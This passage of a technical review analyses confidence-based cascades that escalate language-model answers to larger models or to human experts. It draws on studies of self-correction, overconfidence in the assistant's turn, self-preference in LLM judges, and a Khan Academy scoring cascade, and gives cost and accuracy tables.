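In the same month as AutoMix, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reported results that seem to contradict it. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. Earlier papers had reported large improvements from this procedure, but in those experiments the process stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so the model could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy fell when the model reviewed its answers without that check.

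| Model and test | First answer | Reviews that stop at a right answer | Two reviews without outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a month of yogurt would cost $75, then said it had made a mistake when asked to find problems with its answer. On the maths problems it kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, but when it changed one, it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. Accuracy fell more on common-sense questions, probably because their wrong options sound plausible and asking for a review pushed the model to pick another. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama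 2, and none raised accuracy above that of the first answer.

*AutoMix* cites the finding but argues that a check too unreliable for repairing answers can still help decide which questions to send to a larger model. As an invented example, suppose a small model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its check flags 180 of the 300 wrong answers and 140 of the right ones. If the small model retries the flagged questions, it might fix 36 wrong answers and spoil 56 right ones, leaving 680 correct. If a large model answers them instead, correcting 80% of the errors and failing on 5% of the questions the small model got right, the total rises to 837. Sending 320 random questions to the large model would give about 766.

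A false alarm puts a right answer at risk in repair, but in routing it mostly costs money, because the larger model usually gets the question right too. The router also has a stronger model to supply the new answer.

This argument works only if the check flags wrong answers more often than right ones. Huang and colleagues concluded that the failures came from this step, because the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. If a model's verdicts on its maths are close to random, they are no more useful for routing than for repair. AutoMix therefore probably worked mainly because the model could check its answer against the supplied text. Finding a date in a passage is easier than finding a flaw in an argument. The two papers are compatible, but AutoMix's success is little evidence that self-checking works on tasks where the model has nothing to compare its answer with.

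Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the size of the effect may differ in newer models. Some later evidence is more favourable. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several openly released models. The models robustly corrected these errors as they continued writing, including models without special training in long reasoning. But a planted error may be easier to notice than one the model made itself, for the reasons given in the previous section. Researchers have also begun to train models to correct themselves, and *AhaPro* (2026) gives the example of SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several turns.

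*AhaPro* still describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy beyond some point. The title of the 2023 paper is now too sweeping, since some models do catch errors in their reasoning. But for the small models that answer first in a cascade, a second attempt still looks like a poor substitute for escalation.

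### Checking without a source text

Fanconi and van der Schaar tested a similar trigger on multiple-choice questions with no accompanying text. The questions came from two school science datasets, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and two medical exam datasets, MedQA and MedMCQA. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered first, and the larger model was a Llama with 8 billion. Either the small model or the larger one checked the first answer, by stating its confidence in that answer or through the yes/no probability described earlier. They tried each method once and with five repetitions.

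They used the same measure of gain as AutoMix and found that self-checking was no better than random escalation. Across four methods and four datasets, the gains ranged from −21% to 1%. The method most like AutoMix's, in which the small model rated its answer five times, scored between −13% and −21%. This is to be expected without the source text, but it could also be because the small model was much weaker than AutoMix's and the price gap between the models was much narrower.

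Having the larger model check the answers worked far better on the science questions. With a single yes/no probability, the gain was 118% on ARC-Easy and 38% on ARC-Challenge, compared with −4% and −5% when the small model checked. A pair of Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. On the medical questions, neither checker gave a clear gain.

The larger model's check costs less than a new answer because it writes so little. Fanconi and van der Schaar calculate cost as

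cost = model size × (tokens read + 5 × tokens written)

Suppose a question has 100 tokens and an answer with its reasoning has 200. Writing a new answer with the 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 × (100 + 5 × 200) = 8,800 units. If that model instead reads the question and the small model's answer and writes one token, it takes 8 × (300 + 5 × 1) = 2,440 units, or 28% as much.

AutoMix's tasks are the opposite, with long texts and short answers. For a 3,000-token text and a 50-token answer, having the large model check the answer would cost 94% as much as having it write one, so the operator might as well ask it for the answer. A self-check therefore suits these tasks, while a larger checker suits short questions that need long reasoning.

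### When to ask a person

Fanconi and van der Schaar also add a human expert as a last tier, which AutoMix lacks. They extract two numbers from each check to separate the decision to call the larger model from the decision to ask a person.

To get these numbers, they fit a Bayesian statistical model to 100 marked answers. For each raw score, the model gives a range of plausible chances that the answer is right. The average of that range is the confidence, and its spread (the standard deviation) is the uncertainty. The question goes to the larger model if confidence is low and to a person if uncertainty is high.

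In the experiments, the thresholds started at 50% for confidence and 5 percentage points for uncertainty. If the small model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, give or take 2 points, the system returns it. If the chance is 40%, give or take 2 points, the larger model answers. If it is 40%, give or take 9 points, the question goes straight to a person. The system also passes the question to a person if the larger model's answer is too uncertain.

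This division is weak because both numbers come from the same raw score. The uncertainty mostly reflects how precisely 100 examples can establish what that score means, and it adds no information about the question. The rule also ignores the larger model's confidence. If that model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, give or take 2 points, the system returns it, although most operators would want a person to check it.

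Needless escalation matters more when the question goes to a person, because people's time is expensive. Chang, Kwon and colleagues argue in *CascadeDebate* that cascades with a single model at each tier escalate ambiguous questions too early because the models are underconfident. Their system has several lightweight agents discuss an uncertain question before it moves up a tier.

Fanconi and van der Schaar let the thresholds change while the system is in use. The aim is to minimise a combined risk:

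risk = P(wrong answer returned) + λ_c × average cost + λ_a × P(asking a person)

They set λ_a to 0.1, so asking an expert counts as a tenth of an error. Whenever the system asks an expert, it stores the question with the expert's answer. It then uses batches of ten stored questions to adjust all three thresholds in small steps, in whichever direction lowers the estimated risk. A strict threshold would make the risk jump, so they replace it with a smooth curve for these updates.

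The printed formula for the updates doesn't quite match this aim. It estimates accuracy from the models' calibrated confidence and has no term for the expert's answer. It also counts every question passed to a person as an error and adds the 0.1 to that, which would make the system pass on fewer questions.

Over 1,000 test questions, the cascade accumulated less risk than either model alone on three of the four datasets, with no clear advantage on MedQA. The final version of the paper, *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, adds MMLU and again reports better results than single models in most cases. But the 1,000-question simulation used the datasets' answer keys in place of human experts, so every "expert" answer was immediate and matched the key.

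The system also learns only from questions it has passed to a person. If it returns a wrong answer with high confidence and low uncertainty, no expert sees the answer, and the mistake is never added to the stored data. An operator could catch some of these mistakes by also sending experts a small random sample of the accepted answers.

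## Experiments on whether models trust their own answers too much

In AutoMix, the small model receives its own answer in a new prompt, just as it would receive anyone else's. With a chat assistant, it is simpler to continue the conversation and ask the model how confident it is in the answer it just gave. The answer is then in the assistant's turn, the part of the conversation that holds the model's words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models are more confident in an answer there than when the same answer comes from the user.

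### One answer in two positions

The experiment tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. All six had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to answer requests. In one version of the prompt, the user asks a question, the assistant answers "B", and the user asks how likely that answer is to be correct. In the other, the user gives the question and the answer "B" in a single message and asks how likely that answer is to be correct. The researchers used both versions for all four options of every question.

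They asked for confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and one of seven verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". They converted the labels to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Way of asking | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn | ECE before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
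| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Verbal label | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

Every model was more confident in the assistant's turn with every method, but the gap varied widely. When the prompt asked for a percentage, the gap was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gap was 8, 11 or 22 points, depending on the method. An operator therefore can't correct for the effect by subtracting a standard amount and has to measure it on the model in use.

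The direction of the effect is a little surprising, because chat models tend to agree with their users, a habit called sycophancy, and this should have raised confidence in the user's answers instead. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the position itself acts as evidence, since a model presumably assigned a high probability to any answer it gave.

Their remedy is to copy the answer into a user message before asking for confidence, which needs no retraining and adds little computation. ECE fell by about a third with P(True) and by about half with verbal labels, which brought it below its level before instruction tuning. The models were still overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the assistant's turn and between 135% and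 243% when it was in the user's.

### What chat training does to confidence

Instruction tuning harms calibration more than the chat format does. In a separate experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each model before and after instruction tuning, then added the chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. They used the probabilities that the models assigned to the four options instead of asking about confidence. Instruction tuning raised average ECE by about 13 points, from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format added about 3 more. The increase from instruction tuning ranged from 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy also rose, by about 4 points with instruction tuning and about 1 more with the chat format.

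OpenAI had reported the same problem in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites as evidence that training after the initial text-prediction stage harms calibration. Anthropic's 2022 results came mostly from models without chat training, so they may overstate how well P(True) works in a chat assistant.

One proposed cause of overconfidence is the reward model, a program that learns which answers people prefer and then scores a chat model's answers during training. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models frequently score a wrong answer above a right one that expresses uncertainty. Most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give zero both for a wrong answer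 and for "I don't know". *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that replacing the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer also raised confidence and made overconfidence worse on maths problems.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside Qwen3-4B. They gave it short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, so the model should express doubt when asked whether it is in the blue one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence, 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. Certainty seemed to be the default, produced by a broad set of internal features, while doubt depended on a small set that had to override them. Strengthening twenty of the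 doubt features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences but only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. A numerical score can therefore miss doubt that the model would express in a sentence. The study tested only one small model, without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may do better.

An operator can correct for a shift in the level of confidence by changing the threshold, but *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training can also make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. It tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions, before and after chat training, using token probability as the confidence score. If a cascade had accepted every answer that scored at least 95%, between 96% and 97% of the accepted answers would have been right before chat training, and between 74% and 89% after it. More of the trained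 models' answers would also have been accepted, so a higher threshold might recover some of the loss.

It would not help much with agreement among repeated samples. Huang, Li and colleagues measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varied between samples. Before chat training, this measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78. Afterwards the AUROC was 0.51, hardly better than guessing, and about two thirds of the confident errors came back unchanged when the researchers sampled again. This seems to conflict with Del and colleagues, who got better scores by adding agreement to stated confidence. But the models in Del's study reasoned at length, which gives each run more chances to reach a different answer, while those in Huang and Li's study recalled single facts.

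### The label and the author

In the central experiment, the models rated all four options, so at least three quarters of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones they would not have chosen. The experiment therefore measures what happens when an answer is presented as the assistant's, whoever wrote it. For percentages and verbal labels, one version also asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". This difference could have affected the results. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), short remarks at the start of a prompt raised stated confidence even when they were irrelevant.

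Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran tests without answer options, on school maths, common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU. Average confidence was again higher for answers placed in the assistant's turn, by 8 to 20 points. But on school maths, the gap was about 3 points or less in five of six comparisons for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B, probably because those models solve most of the problems and are confident in either position.

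*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), from a Google DeepMind team, tested answers that a model had chosen itself. Gemma 3 12B first picked one of two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and asked for a final choice. In half the cases the model could see its first answer, and in the rest the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 points and cut the share of changed answers from 32.5% to 13.1%.

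This reluctance to change disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to a different model. The model then switched in 33.2% of cases with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. At least for short answers, who the prompt says wrote an answer therefore seems to matter more than who actually wrote it. Models became more confident in options they would never have chosen when those options appeared in their own turn, and they were no longer reluctant to change answers they had chosen once the prompt named another author. The 2022 models could not recognise their own text, but the chat format now marks which text is theirs.

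Kumaran and colleagues also found an opposite bias. When the first answer was hidden and the advice disagreed with it, the model's confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as the stated accuracy of the advice justified. If a user's complaint has a similar effect, a confidence score taken after the complaint could trigger escalation even when the answer was good.

Changing the label helps less with a model's real mistakes than with planted ones. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's turn, and measured how often 14 open models still reached the right answer. The gap is

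blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The gap averaged 64.5%, meaning that for every 100 errors a typical model overcame in a user's message, it overcame only about 35 in its own turn. Tsui attributes this to training examples that contain almost no corrections, and adding the word "Wait" after the error closed 89% of the gap. But when Tsui moved models' own mistakes into a user's message, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. An escalation trigger only needs the model to doubt an answer, which is easier than correcting it, but the result suggests that models will still accept most of their real mistakes when the answer is presented as the user's.

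### Whether the extra confidence damages a trigger

A uniform rise in confidence does no harm, because the operator can raise the threshold by the same amount. But no threshold can separate a right answer from a wrong one if both score 65% in the assistant's turn, even if they would score 60% and 20% in the user's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted each answer's score in the user's turn against its score in the assistant's turn. Most answers scored higher in the assistant's turn, with no clear overall difference between right and wrong answers. But the rise was largest in a group of wrong answers that scored close to 0% in the user's turn and up to 60% in the assistant's.

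That is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the trigger gets worse. The paper gives no AUROC for either position, and answers near 0% have the most room to rise. The model would also probably choose those answers rarely, so a live cascade would seldom evaluate them. A threshold above 60% would still reject them.

The improvement in ECE is weak evidence too. Exactly a quarter of the rated answers were right, so a model that gave every option 25% would have had an ECE of zero, and almost any cut in confidence would have lowered ECE. When confidence was given as a percentage, moving the answer to the user's turn lowered confidence by 18.1 points and ECE by 17.9. In a cascade, the small model might be right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 80%. The same cut would lower its confidence to about 62%, which is 8 points too low instead of 10 too high.

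Neighbouring verbal labels are about 17 points apart, so an average rise of 27 points is more than one and a half steps. Answers that would have received "high" and "very high" may therefore all receive "very high", and no threshold can then separate them.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from code. Models rating code they had just written raised their scores more for wrong code than for right code, which lowered AUROC from 0.99 to about 0.9. A trigger with an AUROC of 0.9 would still be better than most of those in the previous sections.

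Presenting the answer in a user message takes little extra work, so it is a sensible default. An operator should compare AUROC in both positions on the same marked answers, and choose a new threshold after switching, because scores will be lower and the old threshold will send many more questions to the large model.

### Models that judge their own text

Some systems have a model compare two answers, for example one from a small model and one from a larger model. Many studies have found that models used as judges tend to choose their own answers, a tendency researchers call self-preference. This is not necessarily a bias, because a strong model's answers are often better.

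*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two explanations by using maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. When only one of the two answers to a maths problem was right and Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own, its answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Escalation depends on how models handle these cases, and stronger models tended to do worse on them, although they made fewer mistakes overall.

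Even this does not prove that authorship is the cause, because a model that got a question wrong may fail to recognise the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the substitute just as often, it isn't favouring itself. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control. How much remained varied between models. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 points more often than the substitutes, while Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no difference.

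The two papers also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results with their control, and some Qwen models became more biased.

Other papers from 2026 disagree about self-preference in judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no preference for a judge's own model family after subtracting human ratings of the same answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text, and cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared answers of equal quality; eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. However, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human raters and with six unrelated models, and found self-preference in most of the pairs it tested. In *The Judge Is Not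 Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer made the bias about 8% smaller, so hiding the author's name is unlikely to remove it.

Wataoka and colleagues, whose work *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* also cites, found that judges favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. This may help explain the mixed results, because both a model's own text and text from similar models are usually predictable to it. It would also fit the earlier finding that judges are more likely to accept wrong solutions from models that resemble them.

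A judge may accept a wrong answer out of confusion or out of bias toward its own answers. The two causes harm the user equally but call for different remedies. Presenting the answer as someone else's can reduce only the bias, which was the smaller of the two in Roytburg and colleagues' data. Reducing confusion requires a judge that could have answered the question itself. Among Chen, Wei and colleagues' eleven judges, accuracy at answering correlated strongly with accuracy at judging (0.71 to 0.90, depending on the subject).

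## Stated confidence as the trigger when 2026 models score student work

An overconfident model's stated confidence can still be a good trigger for escalation, as long as the model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) tested this at Khan Academy, an education non-profit that uses AI to score what high-school students say about maths problems. A small model scored each conversation and stated its confidence, and a larger model from the same company rescored those with low confidence. Automatic marking used this idea before it used language models. The Intelligent Essay Assessor, for example, passes an essay to a human rater when its confidence is low.

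### The scoring task

In these tests, a student answers a maths problem and then discusses it with a chatbot for up to four turns. A separate model reads the whole conversation and decides whether the student has shown that they understand one particular point. Burleigh used 2,100 such decisions, drawn from 1,200 conversations about four problems. Three experts made each decision separately, and their majority verdict was treated as the correct answer. They were unanimous on 90% of the decisions.

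The small model writes up to 25 words of reasoning, then its verdict, then a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the verdict is correct. All of this comes in one response, so the confidence score takes almost no extra compute. However, the model is rating a verdict from its own turn, and models tend to be more confident in those.

Burleigh simulated the cascades rather than running them live. Both models in each pair scored all 2,100 decisions, and he calculated what a cascade would have done at every threshold from 1% to 99%. For each pair, he chose the cheapest threshold that kept agreement with the experts within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold achieved this for the Gemini pair, so he used the one with the highest agreement. Choosing a threshold on the same data used to judge it can overstate its performance, but cross-validation gave almost the same scores.

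Only a quarter of the correct verdicts were "yes", so a scorer that always said "no" would be right 75% of the time. For this reason the main measure is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The scorer that always says "no" gets 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

### Three small models and their cascades

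| Small model | Accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | Different numbers used | ECE | Threshold | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 13 | 0.042 | 77% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 36 | 0.073 | 80% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 3 | 0.097 | 99% | 13% |

The large models were right between 91.0% and 92.9% of the time, so the small ones were always close in accuracy. The next table compares each cascade with its two models used alone. The last column gives the delay that the slowest 5% of decisions exceeded.

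| Scorer | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 decisions | Median delay | Slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.783 | $1.64 | 2.0 s | 2.9 s |
| Claude cascade | 0.802 | $2.27 | 2.1 s | 8.2 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.819 | $9.49 | 5.3 s | 14.8 s |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.677 | $0.30 | 0.7 s | 1.2 s |
| GPT cascade | 0.763 | $3.54 | 1.2 s | 10.5 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.770 | $6.88 | 3.4 s | 11.2 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.740 | $0.39 | 1.5 s | 2.1 s |
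| Gemini cascade | 0.783 | $1.09 | 1.6 s | 14.4 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | $5.59 | 9.1 s | 36.2 s |

Haiku's AUROC of 0.857 is higher than most of those in the earlier sections. Haiku also tended to be less confident on decisions that the experts found harder. Its confidence averaged 91% where they were unanimous and 83% where they split, and it tended to be lower where they had taken longer. Burleigh warns that something simpler, such as the length of the conversation, could both lower a model's confidence and slow people down. On the split decisions Haiku's AUROC fell to 0.62, partly because a two-to-one vote is an unreliable guide to the right answer.

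The median delays understate how long some students would wait, because an escalated decision has to wait for both models. With GPT, which escalated almost half of its decisions, the slowest cases took nearly as long as with the large model alone. The delay matters because the chatbot may need the score before it can reply.

### One threshold worked through

In the Claude cascade, Haiku makes every decision first, at a cost of $1.64 per thousand. Its confidence was below 77% on 139 of the 2,100 decisions (6.6%). Sending those to Opus, which costs $9.49 per thousand, adds 0.066 × $9.49 = $0.63. The total is $2.27 per thousand decisions, 76% less than using Opus alone.

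Haiku's kappa with the experts was 0.831 on the decisions it kept and only 0.211 on the 139 it passed to Opus, so low confidence picked out decisions that Haiku handled badly. Opus reached 0.471 on the same 139, which is clearly better but still poor agreement.

By a rough count from these figures, Haiku made about 174 errors, and about 50 of them were probably among the 139 escalated decisions. The cascade's overall kappa implies that Opus removed about 13 errors on balance, at about 10 cents each. Sending everything to Opus would have removed about 25, at about 66 cents each. The trigger therefore cost less per error removed, but it left most of Haiku's errors in place, including more than 120 at a confidence of 77% or higher.

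Burleigh reports no statistically detectable loss when the cascade is compared with Opus. The estimated loss in kappa was 0.017, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.039 to a gain of 0.005. But Haiku alone was only 0.036 below Opus, so the loss would have been small even without escalation. Comparing the cascade with Haiku alone would be a fairer test. On that comparison the cascade gained 0.019, which is small enough that some of it could be chance.

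### When nearly every number is the same

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave only three different confidence values in 2,100 decisions, and its average confidence was about 99%. The cascade escalated 263 decisions at a threshold of 99%, the highest that Burleigh tried. The other 1,837 all had a confidence of 99% or 100%.

Judging from the AUROC, the 263 decisions included roughly 100 of Flash-Lite's 220 errors, a decent share for 13% of the decisions. The remaining 120 or so errors have the same near-certain confidence as more than 1,700 correct verdicts, so in practice the operator can escalate either 13% of decisions or all of them. With Haiku, an operator who wants fewer errors can raise the threshold a few points and escalate slightly more decisions.

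The results are less clear-cut than Burleigh's conclusion that the quality of the confidence signal determines whether a cascade works, with Gemini as the failure. The Gemini cascade closed about 60% of the gap between its small and large models, while the Claude cascade closed about half. Gemini's loss against its large model was 0.026, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.042, which overlaps heavily with Claude's. The Claude cascade stopped at about half because the rule was to stop once it came within 0.02 of Opus, whereas the Gemini cascade could go no further.

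His explanation for GPT-5.4 nano is also doubtful. He attributes its 47% escalation rate to underconfidence, since its stated confidence averaged about 6 points below its accuracy. But he chose the threshold from the results, so understating every answer by 6 points would have lowered the threshold by 6 points without changing the escalation rate. More likely reasons are that nano's confidence ranked its answers less well than Haiku's did, and that nano started 0.093 below its large model, so the cascade had many more errors to correct before it came within 0.02 of that model.

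The choice of small model mattered more than the trigger. Haiku alone was cheaper than the GPT cascade and agreed better with the experts, and it did slightly better than GPT-5.4. The Gemini cascade, which had been considered a failure, matched Haiku's kappa for two thirds of the price, although its slowest decisions took far longer. An operator should therefore compare a new cascade with other models used alone, as well as with its own large model.

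All of this evidence comes from four maths problems, with yes-or-no verdicts and one wording of the confidence question, and the wording can affect the ratings. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answer trivia questions, then asked them to rate their confidence in the same answers under differently worded prompts. Changing the wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% confidence threshold. In a cascade that escalates 7% of its decisions, a shift of that size could double the number of escalations or nearly eliminate them.

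Confidence stated along with the answer did very well in that study, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Sonnet and 0.96 for DeepSeek. Asking three more times and counting matching answers gave only 0.79 and 0.77, because the models often repeated the same mistake. The study used only 99 questions, though, and the two models made eight and nine errors.

### Frontier models searching through documents

Khan Academy's models had all the information they needed in the prompt. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six frontier models on a harder task. The models searched a folder of invented finance and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, three times each, and ended each answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. The folder held only the documents that contained the answers in the "clean" condition, and many irrelevant ones as well in the "buried" condition.

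In the clean condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 97 answers, and 94.8% of those were right. Of the 20 answers it gave 80% to 89% confidence, only 65% were right.

In the buried condition, a threshold of 90% would have given these results for four of the models. The table leaves out answers that came without a number.

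| Model | Answers escalated | Wrong answers caught | Right answers escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 123 | 4 of 26 | 1 of 97 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 of 118 | 14 of 23 | 23 of 95 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47 of 123 | 27 of 32 | 20 of 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 114 | 10 of 31 | 1 of 83 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro have a milder form of Flash-Lite's problem. They seldom expressed doubt, though their answers were nearly always wrong when they did. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol on these questions, but escalating on its stated confidence would have caught far more of its errors.

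Other signals in the same data were more useful than stated confidence. When a model used up its search budget, it still had to answer. This happened to GPT-5.6 Sol 25 times, and 14 of those answers were wrong. Escalating those 25 answers would have caught more than three times as many errors as the 90% threshold did. Gemini 3.1 Pro left out its confidence nine times, and all nine answers were wrong, so a cascade should treat missing confidence as low confidence.

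These figures probably overstate the models' overconfidence. The automatic grader searched each answer for the expected text, so it rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Two of the 41 questions also conflicted with their own source documents. Under the original grading, 72% of wrong answers in the buried condition had a confidence of 80% or more. A provisional regrading cut this to about 50%. Meyer and colleagues had the same problem with their trivia questions, where correcting the answer key raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. A confident right answer that is marked wrong gets counted as an overconfident error, so an operator should read through the confident "mistakes" before setting a threshold.

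### Good calibration without a useful signal

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts the model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The main measure was the Brier score. To separate discrimination from calibration, the table also gives what each model would have scored by stating its own average accuracy every time.

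| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus and Gemini Pro tie on the Brier score, but Opus beats the constant guess by a wider margin, which suggests that its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The test makes this fairly easy, since a model that identifies a question as unknowable can state low confidence without assessing its particular answer. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

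Flash-Lite came last by a wide margin. Its ECE was 0.344 here but only 0.097 on the student conversations, probably mainly because its accuracy was 55% here and nearly 90% on those conversations. A model that is almost always certain looks well calibrated on easy work, so a low calibration error at launch does not guarantee a low error once harder requests arrive.

Michael and colleagues found that the confidence stated by 11 older models rose with the true chance of being right, but not by enough. They asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They used official life tables to find the true chance. For the one-year range, the models stated 34% on average, when the true figure was about 10%. For the 20-year range, they stated 81%, when the true figure was 92%.

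How far stated confidence moved depended on the type of model. The researchers calculated how quickly overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence fully adjusts for difficulty, and a slope of about 1 means that it doesn't adjust at all. Models that reason at length averaged 0.17, and ordinary chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a predecessor of the best small model in Burleigh's study, had a slope of 0.996. The chat models also stated their confidence as a multiple of five 91% of the time, which limits how finely an operator can set a threshold.

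Stated confidence can also look good on very hard tasks without being informative. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, a checking program accepted only about 2% of Claude Opus 4.8's proofs, and the model's calibration error was also about 2 percentage points. A model could get an error that low by stating very low confidence for every proof, as could the smallest 2022 models on programming tasks.

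Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found a case of this kind at middling difficulty. Six models read three short answers to an exam question about happiness and matched them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Lee built the test around a misleading cue, which was that the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. With no extra context in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64% confidence and 63% accuracy, so its average confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. But across four versions of the prompt, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

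DeepSeek V4's did not either. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, so a cascade would have escalated their better answers and kept their worse ones. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when right, with a weak correlation of 0.12. Each model judged the same three texts repeatedly, so the study shows that a misleading cue can make stated confidence unreliable, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

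### Poor calibration with a useful signal

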